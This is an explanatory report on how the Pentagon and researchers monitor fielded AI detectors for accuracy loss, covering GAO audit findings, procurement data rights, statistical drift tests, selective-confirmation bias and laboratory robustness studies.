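The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 tasks, called lines of effort. CDAO's records showed 29 of them unfinished in April 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's schedule, which aimed for 56 per cent completion by fiscal year 2024, 76 per cent by 2025 and 84 per cent by 2026. With 35 tasks finished, or just under 55 per cent, the department was still one task short of its 2024 goal about eighteen months after that fiscal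 year ended.

The number of completed tasks is a poor guide to practice, though. One of the first tasks the services and agencies completed was to appoint or hire people to lead on Responsible AI, which is useful but provides no information about how fielded systems perform. CDAO tracked how many tasks were done but had not developed metrics for whether Responsible AI was being adopted, according to Bureaucracy Times. The department could therefore complete all 64 tasks without knowing how many of its detectors had got worse since testing.

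The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum where the components exchange information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials from four components ran into problems that they said collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what other components did.

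GAO's survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely within the months when the council was not meeting. That may have made the answers somewhat worse than they would be today. But the answers also predate the January 2026 strategy, which directed the department to put speed first. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026 but did not repeat the survey. The council has met again since, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again.

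GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had implemented neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The Pentagon has also been slow to act on earlier advice. In a previous review, GAO asked CDAO to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed. It planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish, but as of September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the older recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration.

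Both new recommendations are sensible, but neither would require anyone to measure a fielded system. A chartered council and a ten-person division could make monitoring easier to organise. The duty to monitor would still come from the testing manual, for the systems it covers.

### Cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth cut the office that wrote the manual from 94 people to about 45, MIT Technology Review reported the following month. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. The office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the testing of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defence.

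The cuts reduced the number of independent staff who can question a test plan, notice that it omits winter conditions, or ask why a programme has not retested after a camera change. They did not directly remove the people who fly a detector over a test range, because the services run most operational tests themselves. There is still little public evidence of how the cuts have affected AI testing. The effect will be hard to measure, because an office with fewer reviewers may report fewer problems whether or not the systems have improved.

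### What contracts let an agency see

Even a well-staffed office cannot monitor a model if its contract gives it no access to the necessary records. GAO examined this problem in an earlier audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). Its auditors studied 13 purchases in depth: four by the Pentagon, four by the Department of Homeland Security, three by the Department of Veterans Affairs and two by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. This is firmer evidence than a questionnaire because auditors can check directly whether a contract contains a clause on data.

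The audit identified six areas of difficulty that officials at all five agencies in the wider review faced. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* lists early testing and continuous evaluation as one area, and rights to data and intellectual property as another. For instance, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share some of its mapping model's outputs with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract. A squadron without such rights might be unable to send its detector's boxes to an independent tester.

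Vendors sometimes offer AI that an agency has not requested. When the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor included a chatbot that was not in the requirements. Such offers can bring upgrades faster, but GAO warns that a purchase without terms specific to AI carries a greater risk of drift. If the contract does not specify how well the chatbot should perform, the agency has no contractual standard to enforce when its answers get worse.

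The Pentagon also buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. These agreements do not always contain the default protections of an ordinary contract, so the negotiators have to decide which ones to add. The Pentagon's access to a model's version history or error logs may therefore depend on whether its negotiators asked for it at the start.

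None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. Pentagon officials told GAO that department policy did not require it, and the Pentagon agreed to change this. For now, an office that has negotiated good access to a supplier's test data has no routine way to share the contract wording with other offices.

As with the survey, GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, and they do not represent all purchases. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, so they provide little evidence of how it buys the language models its staff now use most.

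### Obstacles that practitioners report

Many of these difficulties also arise outside the military. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 for the NIST study that sorts monitoring into six categories. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants included people from companies that build models, organisations that use them and independent evaluators. Rao and colleagues also collected 87 papers, starting with 23 on monitoring and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme.

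Five groups of obstacles cut across every category of monitoring. The table pairs each group with an example from the Pentagon.

| Obstacle | Example from the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Trusted methods and tools | Marines lack Responsible AI tools on classified systems |
| Visibility and transparency | Air Force staff cannot see inside suppliers' models |
| Pace of change | New models are due within 30 days of public release |
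| Incentives and culture | The council stopped meeting while CDAO did other work |
| Resources | The Responsible AI Division filled three of ten posts |

Rao and colleagues do not rank these obstacles, but they stress most the request for guidance on how to monitor, from field studies to incident tracking, which they say practitioners made repeatedly. Participants and papers also reported a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents, and difficulty hiring people with the right skills. Detecting drift was another problem, which is a reason for caution when a programme office reports that it has drift under control.

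The study's workshop participants probably care about monitoring more than most, and the number of times they mentioned a problem does not show how often it causes a failure. The study also concentrates on generative AI, mostly outside the armed forces. Still, practitioners with no stake in GAO's audit described similar problems, which makes it less likely that the Pentagon's difficulties come only from one reorganisation or one secretary's priorities.

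### Audits still to come

The Pentagon's inspector general may add evidence from a follow-up evaluation of its AI recommendations. The office announced the evaluation on 29 June 2026 in DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026), which doesn't name the recommendations or give any findings. Two likely candidates come from the office's early 2025 evaluation of CDAO, which mentions both the governance and the acquisition of AI in its title. At that time, one recommendation to CDAO was closed and the other was "resolved", which the inspector general uses to mean that managers had agreed to act or proposed a remedy, but had not necessarily finished.

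Despite its title, that evaluation covered only CDAO's strategy and policy. The DoW Office of Inspector General left CDAO's acquisition and development of AI products for a possible later study. If the follow-up has the same scope, it will cover whether CDAO produced the documents it promised, but not how fielded systems perform.

No published audit outside the United States appears to cover the monitoring of fielded military AI. Britain has come closest. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed government bodies, but focused mainly on adoption and planning across the civil service. A House of Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), and the House of Commons Defence Committee reported on AI skills and capacity in January 2025. Both committees relied largely on witnesses and written submissions. Such evidence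 can show what a ministry intends, but seldom how often a particular system fails.

Secrecy explains some of this, but it need not prevent a better audit. GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to choose the four Pentagon purchases it examined. Its auditors could draw a random sample of fielded systems from an updated list, ask each unit for its baseline and latest measurements, and find out what anyone did after the last alarm. They could then publish the totals without naming any system.

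## What statistics can detect when the right answers are unknown

Seven of the ten projects in GAO's survey promised continuous monitoring of their system's outputs. A unit can easily log outputs, but it seldom learns promptly which of them were right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and noted that teams measure drift in place of accuracy because ground truth is often missing at run time. How well drift measures indicate accuracy depends on what has shifted.

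### Three ways for data to shift

As before, *x* is an image and *y* is the right answer. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the three cases below. It argues for replacing occasional manual checks with formal tests that have stated error rates. The paper is about hospitals, though the US Office of Naval Research helped fund it.

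| What changes | What stays the same | Name | For the imaginary aerial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(*x*) | p(*y* \| *x*) | Covariate shift, a form of data drift | Snow falls |
| p(*y*) | p(*x* \| *y*) | Label shift | The enemy withdraws most of its vehicles |
| p(*y* \| *x*) | p(*x*) | Concept drift | Farm trucks start to carry ammunition |

Label shift can lower a detector's precision, the share of its "military" boxes that are right, even if the detector treats each vehicle exactly as before. Suppose that one vehicle in ten was military in September. Out of 1,000 vehicles, the detector found 90 of the 100 military ones and wrongly flagged about five others, so its precision was 95 per cent. If the enemy withdraws until only one vehicle in 50 is military, the detector finds 18 of the 20 military vehicles in every 1,000 and still wrongly flags about five others, so its precision drops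 to 78 per cent.

### Comparing new images with old ones

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the average brightness of an image. Let F(*b*) be the share of baseline images with brightness *b* or less, and G(*b*) the same share for new images. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

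D = max over *b* of | F(*b*) − G(*b*) |

With *n* baseline images and *m* new ones, the monitor raises an alarm if

D > 1.36 × √( (*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*) )

With the factor 1.36, the test raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. With 500 images in each set, the threshold is 0.086. If 70 per cent of the September images but only 35 per cent of the December ones fall below some level of brightness, D is at least 0.35 and the test raises an alarm.

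Brightness is only one property of an image, and a new camera might change the texture and leave the brightness alone. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many properties at once. It uses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two images are:

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

MMD² is close to zero if the two sets come from the same source. To set the threshold, an analyst can shuffle the images between the two sets many times and record how large MMD² gets by chance. Dolin and colleagues caution that the test needs a suitable kernel, and more samples when the data has many dimensions.

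### Testing after every image

Both tests assume that someone collects a batch and tests it once. An analyst who repeats a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate every week for a year has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the weeks are independent. Sequential tests avoid this problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one called a conformal test martingale, which works like a running bet that something has changed.

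Each image first gets a strangeness score, for example its distance from the most similar earlier image. The monitor then ranks the new score among the *n* earlier ones:

*p* = (number of earlier scores above the new one + *u* × number of scores equal to it) / (*n* + 1)

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, and the count of tied scores includes the new score itself. An image stranger than nearly all the earlier ones has a *p* close to 0. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

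The bettor starts with a stake of 1. In a simple version, each new image multiplies the stake by 1.5 − *p*. If nothing has changed, this multiplier averages 1, so the bettor cannot expect the stake to grow. But if snow makes each new image stranger than 95 per cent of the earlier ones, *p* is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.45. After 13 such images the stake has grown to about 125.

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches a threshold *c*. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this ever happening without a real change is at most 1/*c*. With *c* = 100, the unit can check the stake after every image indefinitely, and the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

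This strict guarantee makes detection slow when a change follows a long run of ordinary images. In the simple version, the stake typically shrinks to about a hundredth of its starting value over 100 ordinary images, so little is left to bet when the snow arrives. Prinster and colleagues reduce the problem by spreading bets over several strategies. They also test a variant, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a fresh bet at every image and adds up the winnings. Its guarantee is weaker because it will eventually give a false alarm, but on average this takes at least *c* images. With *c* = 20,000 and 1,000 boxes a week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks.

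### What an input alarm leaves open

An alarm from any of these tests is evidence that the inputs changed, but the detector may still be working well. If its developers had trained it on snow, the brightness test would raise an alarm on the first snowy morning even though the detector missed nothing.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when a model's prediction intervals have not become less reliable. Prinster and colleagues showed this with data from a US survey of medical spending, changing the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The intervals were supposed to contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time, and after the change they contained it more often than before. The standard martingale still raised an alarm. Large samples make such alarms more likely because tests can then detect trivial differences. With 50,000 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls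 to 0.0086, so a gap of one percentage point between the two cumulative distributions is enough to trigger an alarm.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how little an alarm reveals about its cause. In its example, a shop's software detects a sudden drop in visits from younger customers. An advertising campaign for older people might have skewed the traffic, which calls for waiting. A rival's sale might have changed what younger people do, which calls for retraining, or a fault might have corrupted the data, which calls for repair. Only outside information can show which explanation is right.

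The farm trucks are the opposite problem, because the inputs stay the same while accuracy falls. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why no input-only monitor can detect this. Anything such a monitor calculates, whether average brightness, confidence or strangeness, depends only on the input *x*, so its distribution cannot change unless p(*x*) does. In the paper's simulations of pure concept drift in two domains, every measure changed by exactly zero.

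### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the simplest way to estimate what share of the boxes are right is to average those scores. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that boxes with a score of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. But a model that is calibrated on its test images is often not calibrated on new kinds of image.

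Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, developed a better method called average thresholded confidence. It takes two steps:

1. On test images with known answers, choose a threshold *t* so that the share of scores below *t* equals the share of wrong answers.
2. On new images, count the share of scores below *t* and use it as the estimated error rate.

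For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 "military" boxes in the test set were wrong. The threshold is set at 0.62 because 50 boxes scored below that. If 120 of 1,000 boxes score below 0.62 in December, the estimated precision is 88 per cent. The boxes below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, as long as the number below it rises and falls with the number that are wrong. In tests on several collections of images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It needs little enough computation to run on every flight, and it would probably give some warning of the effects of snow.

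But accuracy cannot, in general, be estimated without the right answers. For example, a detector may label the common farm truck "civilian" in all 1,000 images of it. The images, confidence scores and old test data could be the same whether 98 per cent or 70 per cent of those trucks are civilian, so they cannot show which figure is correct.

Any method that uses only this information must give the same estimate in both worlds. The true accuracies are 98 and 70 per cent, so the estimate must be off by at least 14 percentage points in one of the two worlds. The midpoint, 84 per cent, is off by 14 points in both. A million more images would not help, because they would also look the same in both worlds. A method that uses random numbers does no better on average.

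Garg and colleagues prove that one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine p(*y* | *x*). That amounts to already knowing the right answers, at least as probabilities.

Even after ruling out concept drift, an analyst would still need to know which of the other shifts had occurred. The detector that flagged 9.5 per cent of vehicles in September now flags 2.3 per cent. If the cause is label shift, because the enemy has withdrawn, its precision has dropped to 78 per cent. Precision is still 95 per cent if the cause is covariate shift, in which the drones now fly where fewer vehicles look military but those that do are as likely as ever to be military. The count of flagged vehicles is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot use it to distinguish them. Garg and colleagues construct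 a similar case, in which a method that is right about one kind of shift must be wrong about the other.

The problem can be solved under assumptions that sufficiently restrict the possible answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several, including pure covariate shift, pure label shift and a limit on how far the joint distribution of inputs and answers can move. A squadron could reasonably assume covariate shift in the week after it changes a camera, because the change doesn't affect the enemy's trucks. It would have much less reason to assume this in the week after the enemy lost those trucks.

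### Tests for harmful shift

Since 2021, researchers have tried to build monitors that respond to falling performance and ignore harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, laid the foundation with a sequential test that uses true answers, which may arrive late. It calculates an upper limit U for the error rate at baseline and a lower limit L for the average error rate since fielding, and raises an alarm when

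L > U + tolerance

The limits account for constant checking, and the false alarm guarantee does not depend on what kind of shift occurs. However, the method needs the true answers, which are difficult to get.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, used a second model in place of the right answers to predict where the first model would make large errors. They tested this on US census data, with one model per state and 250 sets of later or out-of-state data. The test detected 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, and about 2 per cent of its alarms were false. Because it missed more than half of the harmful shifts, it is useful to a unit as an extra warning but not as the only one.

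*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement instead. Its method, D3M, trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its predictions. On batches of ordinary data, D3M records how far the most divergent version differs from the main one. It raises an alarm when this difference is larger on new data than on nearly all the ordinary batches. The table compares D3M with an MMD test and with Detectron, an older disagreement method that needs the original training data and retrains models during operation. In every case the model had actually got worse, and D3M kept its false alarm rate below 10 per cent.

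| Method | Everyday photographs: share detected with 10, 20 and 50 images | Tissue slides: share detected with 10, 20 and 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% |
| Detectron | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

On the photographs, MMD did no better than chance with samples of 20 or more images. D3M did well on the tissue slides, where a change of hospital altered the staining and the scanner, much as a new camera would alter the squadron's images. It also raised few alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, in which the patients changed over time but the model's performance barely did. On a small heart disease dataset, though, its results varied widely from run to run. With 20 patients, it caught 25 per cent of failures on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Disagreement between versions of the model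 also cannot reveal the error on the farm trucks, because every version was trained on the same outdated facts and will label them civilian.

The most promising recent approach spends a few true answers carefully. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess the answers for a large number of unlabelled cases, then use the confirmed cases to correct its guesses. In its basic form:

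estimated error rate = error rate on unlabelled cases, using guessed answers + average of (true error − guessed error) on confirmed cases

If the guesses understate the monitored model's errors, the second term adds the missing errors back. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the guesses are, and good guesses make it less noisy. The false alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the shift.

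Zhang and colleagues tested this on small photographs that got steadily noisier, with one confirmed case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The true error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the confirmed cases, so adding the unlabelled images cut the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no confirmed cases never raised the alarm during the test. The team allowed a total false alarm risk of 25 per cent, and a stricter setting would take longer to raise the alarm.

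Tests that track the average error since fielding are also slow to detect a rise in errors when a system has been in service for a long time. Suppose the detector's error rate is 5 per cent for a year and then jumps to 20 per cent, with an alarm limit of 10 per cent. Even if the unit knew every error rate exactly, the average since fielding would not pass 10 per cent until 26 weeks after the jump. The unit could shorten this delay by restarting the average regularly, but it would get some more false alarms.

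A martingale can be faster if confirmed answers arrive quickly. Prinster and colleagues run one martingale on inputs alone and another on the model's errors. If only the second raises an alarm, that suggests concept drift, as with the farm trucks. This partly answers an objection by Dolin and colleagues, who say that conformal methods cannot tell covariate shift from concept drift. On three datasets with concept drift, the error martingale needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 confirmed cases to raise an alarm, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. A squadron may have very few confirmed cases.

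### How many confirmed answers are enough

Dolin and colleagues include a simple test of whether a system still meets its specification. For the detector, suppose the command requires a precision of at least 90 per cent and wants to know if it has fallen to 80. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

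*n* = [ (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8) ]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. The unit checks 69 "military" boxes and raises an alarm if fewer than about 84 per cent are right.

If the unit confirms only 5 per cent of its detections, it needs about 1,380 detections to get 69 confirmed cases. That takes seven weeks at September's rate of 200 detections a week, or ten days at the later rate of 1,000 a week, provided the same overworked analysts can still confirm one detection in 20.

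Rare errors are much harder to track. Suppose the detector mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle in 0.1 per cent of its boxes, and the rate doubles to 0.2 per cent. By the same formula, detecting this increase takes about 8,000 confirmed cases, which would contain about 8 such errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If 5 per cent of detections are confirmed, that requires 160,000 detections, or about three years' work at 1,000 a week. An army that waited for a statistically significant increase would have hit many ambulances by then. It is better to investigate each such error as soon as anyone finds it.

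These figures assume that the cases are independent. Dolin and colleagues make the same assumption within each period and list it among the limits of their framework. Drone video fits this assumption poorly. If each truck appears in ten successive frames, 69 confirmed boxes may represent only seven trucks, and the test is far weaker than one based on 69 independent cases.

False alarms also increase with the number of sites. If 40 sites each run a weekly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, they will produce two false alarms a week on average when nothing is wrong, and at least one in 87 per cent of weeks. The command could cut the weekly chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent by setting each site's rate at 0.125 per cent. Each site would then need 155 confirmed cases instead of 69 to keep the same power. Dolin and colleagues recommend newer procedures that control the share of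 alarms that are false, which usually lose less power.

An overall average can also hide a serious failure in one group. If trucks make up a tenth of all boxes and accuracy on them drops from 95 to 70 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups, though they consider finding those groups an unsolved problem. Their framework excludes generative models, so it doesn't directly cover an agent whose behaviour changes through the notes it keeps.

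### When the army confirms mainly what it strikes

All these calculations assume that the confirmed cases are a representative sample. In war they usually are not, because an army looks hardest at what it is about to strike or has just struck, and it strikes the targets for which it has the strongest evidence.

Suppose the detector marks 1,000 vehicles as military. Commanders strike 50 of them, all with support from a second source, and 48 turn out to be military, so the confirmed precision is 96 per cent. If only 760 of the other 950 are military, the true precision is 81 per cent, which is well below the command's limit, yet the monitor raises no alarm. Without assumptions about the 950, the confirmed cases show only that the true precision is between 4.8 and 99.8 per cent.

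Doctors have studied the same problem under the name of verification bias, because they tend to do biopsies on patients whose scans look abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
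| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases of disease, or 91 per cent. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the five missed cases represent about 50 among all patients with normal scans. Corrected for the patients who had no biopsy, the estimate is 67 of 117 cases detected, or 57 per cent.

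The correction is very sensitive to single cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one missed case, the corrected figure would have been 87 per cent, and with two it would have been 77 per cent, so one patient out of 500 changes the result by ten points. An army would have the same problem if it checked only a handful of the places where its detector reported nothing and found one or two tanks.

The correction also assumes that the choice of whom to check depends only on the scan result. More generally, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that average error cannot be determined from selectively confirmed cases without further assumptions. A common assumption is that confirmed and unconfirmed cases with the same recorded inputs are alike. This assumption fails whenever a commander picks targets using an intercepted call or an informant's tip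 that is not in the detector's records.

The bias can go in either direction. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model that truly caught 75 per cent of positive cases. It appeared to catch 85 per cent when people mostly confirmed easy cases and 63 per cent when they mostly confirmed hard ones. They then simulated software that advises doctors to skip blood tests with predictable results. Once doctors followed the advice, only the unpredictable tests took place, so a standard measure understated the software's performance by up to 20 per cent. A hospital might withdraw a good tool as a result. The same could happen to a detector if analysts confirmed only the boxes they were unsure about.

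Corbin and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on chance. The software withholds a small, known fraction of its alerts at random, so some predictable tests still take place, and each of those then counts for the many that did not. If π is the probability of confirming a case, the case gets a weight of 1/π:

estimated accuracy = (sum of 1/π over the correct cases) / (sum of 1/π over all confirmed cases)

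Withholding alerts about tanks could get soldiers killed, but an army can get the same benefit by randomising the checks instead. For example, it could send a drone back to one in every 50 boxes, chosen at random regardless of whether anyone plans a strike, and count each result 50 times. Random checks would also supply the fair sample that Zhang and colleagues' method needs. But weighting cannot correct for a category that the army never checks, and a second look from the air will not reveal what is under a truck's tarpaulin.

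### When the opponent chooses the shift

An enemy can choose how the data shift, although most of this theory treats shift as something that just happens. The enemy will prefer a shift that does damage without setting off an alarm. Carrying ammunition in farm trucks does this well, especially if the trucks keep to their usual roads and times, so that the images stay the same.

An enemy may be able to break the assumptions behind a statistical guarantee. The false alarm guarantee of Amoukou and colleagues holds only if cases that look difficult but that the system gets right do not become more common. They consider a large violation unlikely because it would take a shift "specifically targeting those rare observations". That is reassuring for a bank like J.P. Morgan, where they work, but in war an enemy could cause such a shift deliberately by displaying vehicles that confuse the error predictor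 but not the detector. It could also concentrate on cases that look easy but that the detector gets wrong, and the guarantee does not cover missed failures.

An enemy can also set off alarms on purpose. Smoke, tarpaulins or fresh paint might change the images without making the detector less accurate. The martingale's 1 per cent limit does not prevent these alarms because the images really have changed. After several of them, the unit may raise its alarm threshold or stop checking alarms.

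Using the detector can itself cause the shift, because the enemy learns which vehicles get hit. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker who learns the outcome only for cases that score above a threshold, while each new version of the software changes how people behave. Evaluating the next version on those cases without correcting for the selection gives distorted results. The detector would have this problem if it were retrained on struck vehicles while the enemy moved its ammunition into kinds of vehicle that nobody strikes.

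The best defence is to check randomly chosen cases against the true answer, because tests based on these checks do not depend on assumptions about how the enemy behaves. The enemy must not be able to predict the checks, and the army has to keep its original baseline. Suppose the share of farm trucks that carry ammunition rises from 2 to 30 per cent over ten months. An army that compares each month only with the one before is looking for a rise of about three points, and in the first month it would need to inspect roughly 215 trucks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Once the share has reached 30 per cent, an army that still compares with the September baseline of 2 per cent needs to inspect only nine. If it raises an alarm when two or more of the nine carry ammunition, it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change and about a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm.

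## Experiments on recognition systems under changed conditions

Statistical theory gives the odds of detecting a change, but not how much accuracy a real detector loses because of a snowfall or a new camera. Researchers can measure that loss in a laboratory, where they choose the change and know every right answer. Their studies often merge three questions: how far accuracy falls, whether a monitor detects the change, and whether retraining restores accuracy without harming what worked before. The answer to one may not predict the others, since a harmless change may set off every alarm, and retraining after a correct alarm may produce a worse model.

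### How far accuracy falls

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes gathered along an aircraft's path, and it works at night and through cloud. Since the 1990s, researchers have mostly tested radar recognition on MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of images of ten military vehicles on grass. Models now score about 99 per cent on it, so it is hard to tell which are better.

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder successor from China's National University of Defense Technology. The team flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and labelled 194,324 images. The table gives the accuracy of SARATR-X, the model that did best when training and test conditions matched.

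| Change | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All conditions | All conditions | 96.4% |
| Radar band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | One setting | Three other settings | 84.6% |
| Steepness of view | 15° below horizontal | 30°, 45° and 60° | 39.9% |
| Side in view | A 60° arc | The other 300° | 26.4% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 19.5% |

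Accuracy fell by 7 to 12 percentage points with a different radar setting, and by more than 55 with a new viewing angle or scene. In woodland it was 2.7 per cent, barely above the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing among 40 types. One reason new angles cause trouble, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), is that even a small turn can change which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. The changed tests also had smaller training sets, of about 19,000 to 28,000 images compared with 68,000. That can explain only a little of the loss, because the model still reached 89.2 per cent on the new band after training on 28,000 images.

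HDANet scored highest of the ten models in the new scenes, at 33.6 per cent, but its 89.1 per cent in the matched test was not the best. An army that bought the model with the highest matched score would have had a less accurate one in woodland.

Changing cameras can reduce a detector's accuracy a lot or hardly at all. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, used thermal video from two cameras that had filmed the same drone flights. It measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false boxes. On the coarser camera's video, a model trained on the sharper camera scored 0.614, nearly matching the 0.625 of a model trained on the coarser one. On the sharper camera's video, the model trained on the coarser camera scored 0.459, against 0.690 for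 the model trained on the sharper one. The squadron with the imaginary aerial detector moved to a finer camera, the direction in which accuracy fell more in this study, though two cameras are too few to establish a rule.

Some failures begin and end within a single flight, so a weekly average would obscure them. On another thermal dataset, the detector missed 38 per cent of drones in ordinary frames and 65 per cent when a drone was about as warm as its background. In one sequence, the picture's contrast jumped, probably because the camera had adjusted itself, and at that moment the detector lost a drone that was still visible.

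Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained a drone detector on clear video and then tested it with computer-generated fog at ten levels. Its mAP fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.373 in the lightest fog and 0.022 in the thickest. These scores are not comparable with those of Lenhard and colleagues, who accepted a looser fit between box and drone. By the third level, the share of drones the detector found had dropped from 92 to 38 per cent. The remaining boxes were still well placed, and a missed drone leaves no box, so telemetry recorded in fog could look much like telemetry from a sky with no drones.

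The size of the early drop depends heavily on how the fog is simulated. The simulation made it thickest in the middle of the image, where most of the drones were because an operator had kept the camera on them. With even fog, the lightest level lowered the score by less than half as much, and the score at the thickest level was 0.114. Performance still fell fastest at the start, so a test that compares only clear air with thick fog would not show where the decline begins.

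### Whether a monitor notices

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared detectors from three free software libraries on the same changes. They trained models to sort aerial photographs by scene type, then tested them on two collections from other places and sensors. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small standard model, fell from 97.5 to 88.2 per cent on one collection and from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent on the other.

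Eight of the monitors compared a window of 16, 32 or 64 new images with the training data. On the larger drop, the Cramér–von Mises test, which is similar to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images. A monitor based on the Hellinger distance rarely detected it until the window was larger. But these detection rates come only from windows of shifted images, without false alarm rates, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 100 per cent.

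The rates of both missed shifts and false alarms are known for six other monitors, which judged one image at a time. When set to catch 95 per cent of the shifted images, they also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the ordinary ones, which made their warnings almost worthless. They took only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image.

Default settings can also cause the opposite failure, in which a detector misses real drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring periods using tables of numbers rather than images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the drift on up to 90 per cent of the affected days, with few false alarms. Maximum mean discrepancy, with its default kernel, detected almost none of it. A unit that installed it without adjustment could go months without an alert and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

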